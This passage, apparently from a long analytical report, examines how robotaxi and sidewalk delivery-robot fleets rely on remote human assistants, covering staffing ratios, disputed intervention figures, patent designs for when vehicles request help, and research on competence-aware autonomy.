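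Assistants would then make up between a seventh and a fifth of the 1.5 workers per vehicle. The remaining 1.2 or 1.3 would be cleaners, mechanics, charging staff and others. For 400 cars, that comes to 600 workers, including roughly 84 to 112 remote assistants, with 20 to 27 of them on duty at any moment. This assumes that the newspaper counted everyone employed. If it counted only people on shift, the 1.5 workers per vehicle would include only 0.05 to 0.07 assistants.

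If all 1.5 workers per car had been remote assistants, Cruise would have had one on duty for every 2.8 cars. Each car needed help 2 to 4 per cent of the time, so those assistants would have been busy for only 6 to 11 per cent of their shifts. Vogt admitted that Cruise was overstaffed, but it was hardly overstaffed by that much.

This does not prove that the figures are accurate, since both the 2 to 4 per cent and the staffing ratio came from Cruise, which had an interest in making the help look small. But the staffing ratio does limit how much help was possible. If one assistant covered 15 cars and helped one at a time, the cars received help at most 6.7 per cent of the time on average. With 20 cars, the maximum is 5 per cent. Anyone who thinks people were helping for a fifth of the time would therefore have to reject the staffing ratio as well.

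### How the figures changed in the retelling

The newspaper probably caused some of the confusion by giving the size of the whole operations staff and then writing that "the workers" intervened every few miles, as if all of them did so. Brooks described 1.5 people per car interceding remotely. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, wrote of 1.5 "external operators" for every vehicle, though he warned that nobody yet knew exactly what the numbers referred to.

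In *Robotaxi Economics*, the blogger dshr (2023) based a cost estimate on the same reading. The estimate puts the cost of owning a Cruise car at about $90 a day and an Uber driver's pay at $18 an hour, or $144 for an eight-hour day. Adding 1.5 workers at the same pay brings the robotaxi's cost to $306 a day, $162 more than the driver's pay. The blogger concludes that the "remote drivers" would cost more than the drivers they replaced.

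Cruise's own ratio of one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars works out to 1.2 to 1.6 paid hours per car per day, or $22 to $29 at $18 an hour. Remote assistants therefore account for little of the gap that dshr found. The gap remains because Cruise still had to pay the other workers.

The post also argues that most interventions must have been about driving, because cars need cleaning or refuelling only about every 40 miles. That is a sensible inference about how often people helped, but it doesn't establish how many people did each job. At one session per 4.5 miles, 40 miles of driving would take four to eight minutes of an assistant's time, and a single depot visit for cleaning and charging could easily take longer.

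Other mistakes made Cruise look better. *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part III* (Brooks, 2023) said that operators had intervened in almost 5 per cent of rides, apparently mistaking a share of time for a share of trips. If rides averaged five miles, as dshr guessed, and sessions began at random every 4.5 miles on average, about two-thirds of rides would have included at least one. A Slashdot commenter mistook the three-second response time for the average length of an intervention.

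The transit workers' union ATU later used the figures to argue against public spending on robotaxis. It said that each car needed 1.5 support staff and that remote monitors helped every three to five miles, a range that differs from both the newspaper's and Cruise's.

### Whether such a car is autonomous

Brooks had taken almost 40 rides in Cruise cars and thought they were driving themselves. After learning about the assistants, he wrote that he was embarrassed that the company had fooled him. He objects partly to calling the cars driverless, because they get human help every few miles and he takes the word to mean that no human is involved in the driving. He also objects on economic grounds, because removing the driver was supposed to mean that nobody had to be paid to do that work.

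In *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, Marcus proposes three categories: self-driving, driver assistance and remotely assisted driving. He considers the last to be basically driver assistance with the assistant outside the car, but the two differ in an important way, which is who has to notice a problem. A person supervising a driver-assistance system has to watch the road constantly and catch errors the car misses. A Cruise car had no remote assistance session open 96 to 98 per cent of the time, on Vogt's figures, and had to detect for itself when it needed one.

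Marcus's argument about safety statistics is stronger. He points out that published comparisons between human drivers and driverless cars cover cars that had remote help available, and that he knew of no clean data on cars without it. A good crash record therefore reflects the combined performance of the software and the assistants, and does not show how the software would have done alone. Regulators at the time were not asking for the information that might have separated the two.

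The existence of remote assistants was publicly known. When Vogt was asked in 2022 whether Cruise might eventually remove human oversight, he replied "Why?" He said he could offer customers peace of mind by always having a person there to help, according to Popular Science's *CEO of self-driving car company admits that humans may always be part* (2022). Marcus had also known that remote operators existed, but he was surprised by how often they were involved.

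Vogt argued in 2023 that 2 to 4 per cent was already low enough that reducing it much further would bring no huge cost benefit, especially since human review was useful in some situations. His cost argument holds up well. General Motors was spending an average of $588 million a quarter on Cruise, according to newspaper figures that dshr quotes. Spread over 400 cars, that is about $16,000 per car per day. Even if assistants cost several times dshr's $18 an hour, halving the number of requests would have saved almost nothing by comparison.

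Marcus thought that no commercial product could make a profit if it needed remote operators nearly that often. Brad Templeton, posting as brad (2023), disagreed in *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*, arguing that requests a few times an hour were not about safety and did not hurt commercial viability. The staffing ratio supports Templeton on commercial viability, since having one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars cuts at least 93 per cent of the hours that drivers would have worked. Vogt expected a larger fleet to need fewer assistants per car, and Waymo's 70 assistants for 3,000 vehicles in 2026 suggest that he was right about the direction.

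How often vehicles need help could still matter to profits once the other costs fall. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) calls the rate of human intervention the key metric for the industry because it will determine profitability. That is probably too strong if it refers only to remote assistance. A two-second confirmation and a visit from a roadside crew both count as interventions but differ greatly in cost.

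If requests cost little, as Vogt argued, engineers can let a car ask for help early. Cruise's spokesperson said its cars often did, for example when construction blocked the planned path or the car needed help identifying an object. Cruise could perhaps have doubled the distance between sessions by making its cars slower to ask, without improving their driving. The distance of four to five miles between sessions therefore does not show how well the cars drove, a point neither side emphasized.

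Brooks has since relaxed his rule, but his opinion has not changed. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he counts a "watered down" service with remote operators towards his old prediction about driverless taxis in 50 American cities. He still excludes cars with a safety driver in a front seat.

### The figure that Cruise did not give

Cruise did not disclose the most useful number, the share of sessions in which human input changed what the car did. Vogt wrote that "many" sessions ended before a person looked and that "many" were quick confirmations, but he gave no number for either. Cruise's disclosures are compatible with a person changing the car's behaviour in one session out of ten or in eight out of ten. At one session per 4.5 miles, the first rate would mean a change every 45 miles and the second a change about every 5.6 miles.

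Measuring the share would require a record of what the car planned to do when it requested assistance. An engineer could compare that plan with what happened after the response and sort the sessions by whether the car resolved the matter itself, carried out its original plan after a person approved it, or did something different because of the person.

Approvals are hard to interpret because a "yes" left the car's plan unchanged but may still have ended a blockage. It did so if the car would otherwise have stood in the lane until somebody replied, but changed nothing if the car was going to proceed in two seconds anyway. To distinguish these cases, Cruise would have needed to know how long the car would have waited for a reply, or to replay the scene in simulation with no answer.

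A breakdown of the 1.5 workers by job would replace the staffing estimate above with an actual figure. The spread of session lengths would show whether a few very long sessions took up most of the assistants' time. A count of missed requests would also help.

The assistants could still be needed even if few of their sessions changed the outcome. If only one session in a thousand stopped a car from doing something dangerous, that would still happen once every 4,500 miles.

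## Remote help for delivery robots and delivery vehicles

A sidewalk delivery robot is a wheeled locker that carries groceries or meals to a nearby customer. It has no passengers to strand, and it is light and slow enough that it can usually stop at once without endangering anyone. An unanswered request for help therefore usually only delays the delivery.

Some rules set a robot's speed limit by its weight. South Korea limits outdoor robots that weigh more than 100 kg to 10 km/h and lets lighter ones reach 15 km/h, according to 전 (2026), in *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상*.

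Low speed also makes remote driving more practical. During a signal delay of 300 milliseconds, a car at 30 mph travels 4 metres, while a robot at 3 mph travels 40 centimetres. This advantage shrinks as the robots get faster. The newest ones from Serve Robotics, an American operator, can reach 11 mph, and at that speed they travel 1.5 metres during the same delay.

A delivery robot that stops on a kerb ramp may block a wheelchair user, and one that stops halfway across a road is in the path of cars. A robot that is unsure can wait safely on the pavement, so it makes sense to involve a person before the robot leaves the kerb.

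*A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes a video from Los Angeles in which a Serve robot repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. Serve replied that nobody had been controlling the robot remotely. The robot's safety system, meant to make it yield to pedestrians, had put it in his path.

### How four operators use remote staff

When Starship Technologies launched its six-wheeled robots in London and other European cities, Fortune (2016) reported that employees would drive them remotely until the robots had learned their delivery areas better. Starship Technologies (2025) later called the robots "fully autonomous" at Level 4. The company's web page *Leading the world in autonomous delivery* calls them "99% autonomous". People presumably now step in only for exceptions, but the percentage does not show whether they steer the robot or just confirm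 that it may proceed.

Serve Robotics writes in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, an annual report to the American securities regulator, that remote supervisors monitor the fleet over video and help at road crossings or when a robot cannot get past something. The supervisors also seem to be able to drive the robots, because the report mentions "remote piloting services" and says that a robot will brake by itself if a supervisor's command puts it at risk of a collision. That protection would be much less necessary if supervisors only answered questions.

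Serve calls its robots Level 4, by which it means they can operate without humans in the loop "for periods of time". Under SAE's stricter definition, if a person has to supervise a robot while it crosses a road, either the crossing is outside the robot's operational design domain or the robot is not at Level 4 during the crossing.

Serve also writes that human support is useful "especially when it comes to high consequence safety-critical decisions", whereas the robotaxi industry's best-practice guide assumes that remote assistance is not safety critical.

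Coco Robotics keeps operators ready to take over the driving. According to *One Operator Manages Many Robots*, by the investor-research firm Sacra, they watch several robots on a video-game-like screen and can take control in under 300 milliseconds. That is probably the time the system takes to hand over the controls, because a person watching several robots will often need longer to notice a problem. Sacra's *Robots per Operator Drive Delivery Profitability*, based on an interview with two Coco executives, quotes the remark that every autonomous vehicle company "has somebody watching". This is too broad if Waymo's account of its assistants is right, but it fits Coco and Serve.

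The best figures come from Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery app Baemin. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company's service in Seoul's Gangnam district began in February 2025 with four robots and now has more than 20. The robots run 14 hours a day and cover more than 7,000 km a month autonomously. Remote controllers monitor them and intervene when necessary. An article in the business daily 이데일리, *배민 로봇 딜리 상용화 2년, 배달 거리 늘고 시간 줄었다* (2026), also gives the number of robots per controller.

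The essay *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot* reports estimates for the whole industry from researchers who interviewed people working in it. The table shows these estimates next to the companies' figures.

| Operator | Figure | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starship | 100 robots per employee | 2016 | A forecast, which Fortune reported |
| Starship | 99 per cent autonomous | Undated | Not defined; Sacra gives it as a share of time |
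| Serve | Under 5 per cent of miles teleoperated | Undated | A goal, according to Sacra |
| Serve | A third fewer supervisor interventions | December 2026 | A change during the early rollout of new software, from a starting level that Rojas does not give |
| Baemin | 2–3 robots per controller at first, now more than 20 | December 2026 | Staffing ratio, from 이데일리 |
| Baemin | 99.2 per cent | December 2026 | Share of distance without human intervention, from Lee |
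| Industry | 3 robots per operator, or about 7 in the most advanced fleets | 2026 | Second-hand estimates in *The Salary Hiding Inside the Robot* |

The staffing ratio matters more for delivery robots than it did at Cruise, where assistants' pay was tiny next to the company's other spending. A delivery robot competes with a courier for a few dollars per order. At $18 an hour, the wage used earlier for an Uber driver, one operator for every three robots adds $6 to the cost of each robot-hour. One for every seven adds $2.57, and one for every 20 adds 90 cents.

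### What 99 per cent leaves out

Baemin's 99.2 per cent is the easiest of these figures to interpret because it is a share of distance. The remaining 0.8 per cent is 8 metres in every kilometre, a little more than the width of a two-lane road. If a typical route crosses several roads per kilometre, as seems likely in central Seoul, remote staff cannot be steering the robots through every crosswalk, which would contradict the headline on Rojas's article.

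Controllers could still be approving every crossing. If a robot waits at the kerb until a controller checks for traffic through its cameras and presses "go", and the robot then crosses by itself, the controller has not driven it any distance. Whether the approval counts as an intervention depends on Woowa's definition. Starship's 99 per cent figure has the same weakness. Its robots cross 125,000 roads and driveways a day, so if people approved one crossing in ten, they would make 12,500 decisions a day without necessarily lowering that figure.

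Measuring autonomy by time and by distance can also give very different results. Suppose a robot takes 30 minutes to make a delivery and spends five of them stuck behind a parked scooter until somebody tells it to go round. If it then drives round by itself, it was autonomous for 100 per cent of the distance but spent a sixth of the time waiting for a person. The time figure is more informative for the customer and for anyone trying to get past on the pavement.

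The distance helps explain how one controller can look after the whole Gangnam fleet. If 7,000 km is 99.2 per cent of the total, people are involved in about 56 km a month. Driving that distance remotely at 4 km/h would take 14 hours, while the service runs for about 420 hours a month. The controller's remaining work would be watching, making decisions and dealing with stationary robots, which a share of distance does not measure.

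### From remote driving to stepping in

Starship originally planned for an employee to drive a robot while it became familiar with an area, for the robot then to take over more of the route, and eventually for one employee to look after 100 robots. The evidence that Starship followed the first two steps is fairly good, because a fleet of its size would otherwise be very hard to run. By August 2026 it had more than 3,000 robots in eight countries, according to an interview article by 전 (2026), *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화*. But the 2016 start and the claim of 99 per cent do not show how quickly the change happened, or whether the company ever reached 100 robots per employee.

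Baemin's figures show that human interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level since the service began, as Rojas reports, while the number of robots per controller has grown roughly eightfold, from two or three to more than 20. The two changes should match closely if interventions take up most of a controller's time and each robot makes about as many deliveries as before. The company may also have set its staffing by the size of its fleet. A controller could not have looked after 20 robots when there were only four, and with a fleet of just over 20, the ratio cannot go much higher, however capable the robots are.

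Further gains may come slowly. In August 2026 the head of Woowa's robotics laboratory, Kim Byung-oh, said that the robots already did about 99 per cent of the driving and that the company was working hard to reduce the last 1 per cent, for example by improving the software for bad weather.

Serve describes a similar change but gives less evidence for it. It announced robots capable of Level 4 in January 2022. Serve says in its annual report that supervisors no longer have to oversee the robots' movement in certain environments, so one person can oversee several deliveries at once. Its latest software replaces hand-written navigation rules with a single learned model and, according to Rojas, also raised speeds by more than half in difficult, crowded places. If interventions took up all of a supervisor's time, a third fewer interventions would let each supervisor cover one and a half times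 as many robots. The gain would be smaller if supervisors still had to watch every crossing.

### Who helps when a robot is stuck

Some delivery robots also rely on staff who work near them. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours over two weeks in two Seoul districts with state-supported robot trials, walking alongside the robots and interviewing people who worked with them. They found that field operators followed the robots on foot, wearing casual clothes and face masks to blend in. The operators carried phones and controllers that let them change a robot's route or speed. They hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their orders and came out only if somebody had trouble. In the morning, they drove the robots manually to their waiting places.

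Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy". Their evidence is strong for the two districts because they watched the work there, but it does not establish that Baemin or any American company does the same. It also shows how staffing ratios can mislead, since a company could truthfully report one remote operator for every 20 robots while several more employees followed those robots down the street.

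The robots also made work for shops. Staff at the 15 businesses in the study had to carry orders outside, load them, and watch an app that was separate from their till. If an order was too big for one robot, they split it and called another with an "SOS" button. Counts of remote interventions don't include any of this work. Kim seems aware of the danger, since he told 전 that a robot service isn't good if it gives shop owners new burdens.

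Passers-by also help, though not reliably. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes a study of a robot that ran into uncertain situations on and around a university campus, where 29 people stepped in to help it over 15.5 hours. With the same version of the robot, six people helped in three hours at a quiet site and four in two and a half hours at a much busier one. Based on the study's average foot traffic, about one passer-by in 220 helped at the first site and one in 1,060 at the second. The counts are small, but they suggest that a robot at a busy site cannot count on getting help.

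Earlier studies found a similar mixture. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites observations of people in Estonia freeing delivery robots from snow, and of people in an American city who sometimes helped stuck robots and sometimes ignored them. Rojas mentions a study of online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot. After a robot started moving again, one person walked beside it with both arms around it. People probably film and share such scenes because they are unusual, so the videos don't show how often they happen.

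Whether companies should count on help from bystanders is disputed. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) discusses spontaneous assistance as a possible strategy for robots in trouble, but the Estonian researchers objected that bystanders would be giving delivery companies free labour. Such help could also make the companies' statistics look better, because a company may record no intervention if a stranger lifts a robot out of a snowdrift before anyone in the operations centre responds.

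### What Serve tells its investors

Serve is listed on Nasdaq, so it has to publish information that Starship and Coco, which are private, can withhold. In its annual report, Serve discloses that outside vendors provide some of its remote piloting, partly from centres abroad. It also lists human supervision among the possible causes of injuries and recalls, and acknowledges that incidents involving disabled people have led some jurisdictions to ban or restrict pavement robots. The description of Serve's operations is more credible because a company can face legal action if it misleads investors. The warnings are weaker evidence because lawyers list many risks that may never materialise.

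The report also puts Serve's staff at 380 at the end of 2025, with 49 per cent of them in operations. Serve had a little over 2,000 robots at the time, or about 11 for each operations employee. Like Cruise's 1.5 workers per vehicle, this figure is not a staffing ratio. The staff count also leaves out the vendors' pilots, and not every robot works every day.

Investors have asked Serve Robotics for better figures. On its third-quarter 2025 earnings call, the company was asked whether an acquisition would improve its ratio of humans to robots, and management replied that it was too early to give numbers. In August 2026, an analyst asked how the company measured its autonomy. In Serve Robotics' *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Ali Kashani answers that the robots are getting faster, safer and more reliable, and promises more detail later. The reduction of a third followed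 in December, still without a starting figure, so it could mean a fall from three interventions per mile to two or from 0.3 to 0.2.

Serve's accounts do not settle the matter either. Its gross margin in the second quarter of 2026 was minus 271 per cent, which means it spent about $3.70 to earn each dollar of revenue. Some of that money paid for supervision, but underused robots would produce a large loss even if they never needed help, and Serve had just reported a fall in orders from Uber. BTW Media's *Serve Robotics has to prove the delivery not the robot* points out that there are no public figures for the rate of remote assistance in Serve's deliveries or the ratio of supervisors to active robots.

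### Nuro's delivery vehicles

Nuro's delivery vehicles drove on the road instead of the pavement. Its R2 was a small electric van with compartments for goods, no seats and a top speed of 25 mph. In February 2020 NHTSA exempted it from rules on mirrors, windscreens and reversing cameras that made little sense without a driver. With nobody inside to protect, the R2 could brake hard or swerve into a kerb to avoid hitting a pedestrian. But unlike a pavement robot, it shared lanes with cars, so it could not safely stop in place whenever it was unsure what to do. Nuro planned at that time to use remote operators who would monitor the vehicles and could take over the driving.

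In 2024 Nuro shifted from running its own delivery fleet to supplying its driving system to carmakers and transport companies, and in 2025 it agreed to provide the system for robotaxis on Uber's network. Its remote staff had earlier served as standby drivers, but in its 2026 answer to Senator Markey, Nuro described assistants who give limited input that the vehicle can reject.

The new business may not have caused that change, since better software would also have reduced the need for remote driving in delivery vans. But it gives Nuro a stronger reason to avoid remote driving, because passenger cars go faster and a mistake can hurt the people inside. Selling the system also means that one company writes the software and another runs the cars, so they have to agree on who employs the assistants and who pays when the software needs help too often.

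## How a vehicle decides when to ask

How often a fleet's vehicles request remote assistance depends on how well they drive and on when engineers have programmed them to ask. Companies publish little about this, and most of the available detail comes from patents, which describe designs that a company may never have deployed.

### What triggers a request

The simplest trigger is a list of named situations. *Remote assistance for autonomous vehicles in predetermined situations* (Fairfield, Herbach and Furman, 2019), a Waymo patent, gives the example of an unprotected left turn, where the car has a plain green light and must cross oncoming traffic. Right turns on red, blocked lanes and temporary stop signs could also go on the list. A situation qualifies if the car can recognise it, send a useful question about it and interpret the answer automatically. The car may request a check even when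 its own data show that the turn is safe, and in some versions it waits for a "release" before moving.

The inventors add that engineers may keep the list short to avoid delays, or because they have too little bandwidth or too few assistants. Staffing can therefore affect what a car does alone, regardless of its capabilities.

*Remote assistance for an autonomous vehicle in low confidence situations* (Fairfield and Herbach, 2016) uses a running score instead of a list. Google applied for this patent in March 2014, on the same day it filed the original application for the list. The car updates a confidence level, for instance a probability between 0 and 1, as sensor data arrive, and sends a request when the level falls below a threshold. Confidence may fall because the car can't tell whether a shape is a pedestrian, because road signs are not where its map shows them, or because bushes hide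 part of a junction. A sensor warning or a disagreement between two of the car's systems can also lower it. Factors that affect safety may count for more.

In this design, the assistant can also reply with a new "level of caution", which changes how certain the car must be before it acts. Unlike an ordinary answer, which settles only the current problem, this changes when the car will ask for help, at least for a while.

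A vehicle may also perceive the scene accurately and still have no acceptable path. A Zoox patent covers requests for help sent when an event on the route lowers confidence in the vehicle's path below a threshold. A related application, *Interactions Between Vehicle And Teleoperations System*, describes one form of help, in which the operator alters the virtual corridor where the vehicle may drive. The vehicle then generates several trajectories inside the corridor, selects the one with the highest confidence level, and can request the operator's confirmation. In such a case, the vehicle may be able to drive the new path but need a person to move the edge of the corridor first.

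Lack of progress is a cruder trigger. Fairfield and Herbach suggest that confidence might begin to drop after a car has been stuck for one minute or five. A timer works even when the software has misinterpreted the scene, for example by treating a parked lorry as the end of a traffic queue. But it only catches mistakes that leave the car standing still, so a car that drives into a closed lane with high confidence won't set it off until it gets stuck there.

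Some designs try to predict where vehicles will need help. *Predictive Teleassistance System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stentz, 2018), an Uber patent application, proposes doing this using past requests, live traffic and the schedules of concerts or sports events. Before a vehicle reaches the predicted location, a person chooses another route, a lane or an instruction to wait, and one choice can cover several vehicles heading for the same place. Because the operations centre usually makes contact first, this would fall outside what Shi and colleagues call reactive remote assistance, which begins with the vehicle's request. Stentz also allows a vehicle that detects trouble ahead to send an early inquiry.

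*Systems and Methods for Dynamic Data Buffering for Autonomous Vehicle Remote Assistance* (Eperjesi, Huang and Zhukov, 2022), a later Uber patent application, describes a vehicle that starts saving or transmitting sensor data when a request for assistance looks likely, for instance because the map marks a place with a history of requests. If the vehicle then makes a request, the assistant can replay how it got into the situation.

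For safety, a vehicle may need to ask for help before it reaches a situation the system "cannot manage", in SAE's words. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that such a situation could already involve unreasonable risk.

The triggers overlap. In Fairfield and Herbach's main example, a fallen tree blocks the road and hides other cars. The software may not recognise the tree, and the car has been stationary for some time. The car might send one request to identify the obstacle and another to find out how to get past it. Any breakdown of requests by cause therefore depends on how engineers label such cases, and the total depends on whether they count this one as one request or two.

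Little is public about what makes vehicles in today's fleets ask for help. May Mobility's approval rule starts from what a vehicle may do without asking, rather than from a list of hard situations. Interiano writes only that Aurora's trucks send triggers in "certain scenarios". Waymo evidently still values the confidence threshold, since it filed a continuation of the 2014 application in September 2024, but the filing doesn't prove that its cars use one. The continuation was still under examination in May 2026, according to Prosecution Insights' *Remote Assistance for an Autonomous Vehicle in Low Confidence Situations*.

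### A simple asking rule

Any threshold has to sit somewhere, and a little arithmetic shows what its position should depend on. The rule below is an illustration, and no company has said that it uses it. Suppose that:

- p is the chance that the vehicle makes an error if it proceeds alone
- q is the chance that it makes an error after receiving advice
- L is the loss from an error
- c is the cost of the delay while it waits for advice

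If the vehicle proceeds alone, its expected loss is pL. If it asks, its expected loss is qL + c. It should therefore ask when pL is greater than qL + c, which is the same as

(p − q)L > c

or p > q + c/L. Let L be 1,000, c be 2 and q be 0.001. The units don't matter, only that an error is 500 times as bad as a delay. The vehicle should then ask whenever p exceeds 0.001 + 0.002, or 0.003.

At that threshold, 997 out of 1,000 vehicles would have been fine without help. If a car is 99 per cent confident, p is 0.01, and asking is still worthwhile because it reduces the expected loss from errors by 9 at a cost of 2. Most requests under a sensible rule like this will look unnecessary afterwards, which is consistent with Waymo's statement that its cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed.

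The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey wrote that using remote assistants raises questions about the "true level of autonomy" companies have achieved. A request rate alone could not answer those questions, because it depends on q, L and c as well as p. For example, two fleets that drive equally well would request help at different rates if one had quicker assistants.

The rule is hard to apply because p is hard to estimate. If a car has handled 1,000 similar scenes without a mistake, engineers can rule out an error rate above about 0.003 with 95 per cent confidence, but they can't rule out anything lower. That only just reaches the threshold in the example, and engineers will not have 1,000 cases of rare scenes. Fixed lists are probably attractive partly because they let staff use their judgement where they have no good estimate of p.

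#### If the advice is worse than engineers think

Suppose the engineers believe that q is 0.001 but it is really 0.005. The correct threshold would be 0.007, but the vehicles still ask at 0.003. A vehicle with a p of 0.004 would have an expected loss of 4 if it drove on. By asking, it raises its expected loss to 7, with 5 from bad advice and 2 from the delay. For any p between 0.003 and 0.005, asking makes an error more likely even if the answer arrives instantly.

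An underestimate like this could easily happen. Scenes that confuse the software may also confuse a person who sees them through cameras for a few seconds, as the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin suggests. An average over all requests would hide the problem, because assistants presumably make very few mistakes when they check whether a car is empty. Engineers would need a separate q for each kind of question.

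#### If the assistants are busy

Now suppose q is back at 0.001 but a surge of requests raises the cost of delay from 2 to 20. The threshold rises to 0.021. The car with a p of 0.01, which should ask on a quiet day, should now drive on. If its threshold is fixed, it will ask anyway and lengthen the queue for other cars.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but may request a confirmation check. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on a Saturday in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. A spike in these requests created a backlog, and the late replies added to the congestion.

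A comment from Stanford CIS, an internet and society research centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. The value of c for a single car leaves out the delay to the cars it blocks. If one waiting car holds up four others and each of the five delays costs 2, the total is 10, and the threshold should be 0.011 even before any backlog forms.

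Cars should not necessarily ask less in an emergency, because a power cut may also make junctions harder, for example when police officers are directing traffic by hand. If p rises to 0.03, asking is still worthwhile at a delay cost of 20, because it saves 29. Operators can also keep the queue short. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its tacticians are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, adds staff or moves sessions to another centre.

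### Competence-aware systems

The asking rule assumes that somebody knows p and q. A competence-aware system tries to learn something similar from the way people respond. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, a paper whose senior author is Shlomo Zilberstein, set out the idea with four levels of autonomy, which are not SAE's levels:

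- At level 0, a person performs the action manually.
- At level 1, the robot proposes an action and waits for approval.
- At level 2, the robot acts while a person watches and can override it.
- At level 3, the robot acts with nobody involved.

People give feedback as they help. At level 1 they approve or disapprove, and at level 2 they override the robot or leave it alone. The robot uses these responses to estimate how people will react in each situation. It then chooses the plan with the lowest expected penalty, including a penalty for using human help. For example, if crossing at one place means waiting for approval, a longer route may have a lower penalty.

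An "autonomy profile" specifies which levels of autonomy the robot may use for each action in each state. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), a follow-up paper, requires that the chosen plan never use a level the profile forbids. The robot must get a person's permission before trying a forbidden level, a process Basich and colleagues call gated exploration. They recommend starting with tight limits where failure would have serious consequences, such as near pedestrians, and looser limits where testing has shown little risk.

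They define the system's competence as the level of autonomy that would be optimal for a given action and state if the robot knew exactly how people would respond. Competence in this sense depends on the people as well as the robot, so a robot whose supervisor underrates it has low competence, however good its software is.

Basich and colleagues prove that the robot will eventually settle on this level if people give consistent feedback and their standards stop changing. The robot must also keep encountering every situation, and people must be willing to permit each level on the way to the best one. The robot may still end up with little autonomy if it can't perceive a difference that matters. In one example, a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and it can't tell them apart, so correct approvals and refusals look random to it.

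#### The delivery robot experiment

The researchers tested the design on a simulated delivery robot that had to cross roads and go through doors on a campus. Some crosswalks had better visibility than others, but the robot's model did not include visibility. The doors came in three colours whose meaning changed from building to building. At these obstacles the robot could at first only request approval or hand over to a person, while elsewhere it could act alone. The table shows the percentage of actions in each episode that the robot performed in each way as it repeated one delivery.

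| How the robot acted | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (level 0) | 12.5 | 25.0 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| With approval (level 1) | 45.8 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised (level 2) | 0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alone (level 3) | 41.7 | 12.5 | 81.8 | 87.5 |

By episode 150, the robot had received about 275 feedback signals, averaged over ten trials. It chose the optimal level in almost every state that its plan could still lead to, and in about 90 per cent of all states. The rest were mostly states it had stopped visiting. When the researchers gave it random deliveries, it needed about 375 signals and 450 episodes to choose the optimal level in close to 100 per cent of all states.

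The manual share was the same at the end as at the beginning, but the robot no longer waited for approval. In between, people supervised half of its actions for a period. Basich and colleagues note that the robot sometimes learned to go around a car park to avoid crosswalks with poor visibility, so some of the gain may have come from a change of route. A commercial fleet could reduce its requests in the same way without getting better at crossing roads.

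The paper also simulates a car that must enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. The car can safely stop and wait for approval before it pulls out, but not once it is in the oncoming lane, so the researchers initially allow only manual control or supervised driving there. A fleet that doesn't supervise its cars continuously can't offer supervised driving, so its cars have to resolve any uncertainty before they pull out.

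These results show that the method works when the simulated feedback behaves as the theory requires, but not whether tired people on a night shift would answer as consistently.

### Where commercial fleets match this design

Commercial fleets share several parts of the design, but no company has described a complete competence-aware system.

| Part of the design | What is public about commercial fleets |
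|---|---|
| Several levels of human involvement | Matches. Motional's assistants approve plans, Serve's supervise crossings, and Tesla's can drive as a last resort |
| Limits on what the vehicle may do without approval | Matches at May Mobility, with its "pre-approved driving behavior" |
| Learning from people's responses | Partly matches. Motional describes using them as training data |
| A person's permission before the vehicle gets more autonomy | Probably matches, since staff test and release new software |
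| Learning during service, after each response | Differs at Waymo, which describes tested updates for the whole fleet |
| The cost of human help as part of the vehicle's plan | Nothing public |
| A separate estimate of how people will respond in each situation | Nothing public |

The largest known difference is when the learning happens. In the simulation, a person's response can change the robot's plan for its next trip. Waymo (2023) describes regular software updates that go to every car after rigorous testing. This is slower, but one assistant's bad answer can't immediately change how thousands of cars behave.

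#### Assistance records as training data

Motional gives the clearest public statement about learning in its letter. It says that path plans people have reviewed, together with the vehicle's data, "can become high-confidence training data" that reduces the need for help across the fleet. Motional doesn't say how much of its training data comes from this source. Aurora records sessions and reviews them to improve its product, which may or may not include training the driving software. *Predictive teleoperator situational awareness*, a Zoox patent by Gogna, Levinson and colleagues (2021), describes a system that records the operator's input and the guidance sent to the vehicle. May Mobility uses some of its records to train people instead. When an assistant could have handled a session better, the company builds a simulation of the event for practice.

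Assistance records only cover situations in which the vehicle asked for help. If engineers retrain a trigger on thousands of requests that people answered with "yes, go ahead", the vehicle will learn to ask less often in such scenes, which is useful. But the records contain no examples of the vehicle driving on when it should have asked. Engineers have to find those elsewhere, for example by reviewing crashes, hard braking and complaints, or by running recorded drives through newer software.

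The answers also need checking before they become training data. Otherwise, a wrong answer that harms one trip will train the rest of the fleet to make the same mistake.

Koopman warns against the appealing idea that robotaxis just need a little help while they are "learning", and considers the safety argument for it broken. He is right that learning can't excuse present risk, since later software improvements can't protect a car that acts on bad advice today. The evidence is a little better for the separate claim that fleets learn from the help.

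### Why requests become rarer

The asking rule helps separate three possible causes of a fall in requests. Better driving lowers p, the real chance of an error. Retraining the trigger changes the vehicle's estimate of p, which may become more accurate or merely lower. Staff can also change a rule by moving the threshold or taking a situation off the list. Only better driving necessarily reduces the mistakes the vehicle makes on its own.

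Motional reports that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual static obstacles. By March 2026 the share had fallen to about 6 per cent, which the company attributes to better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles.

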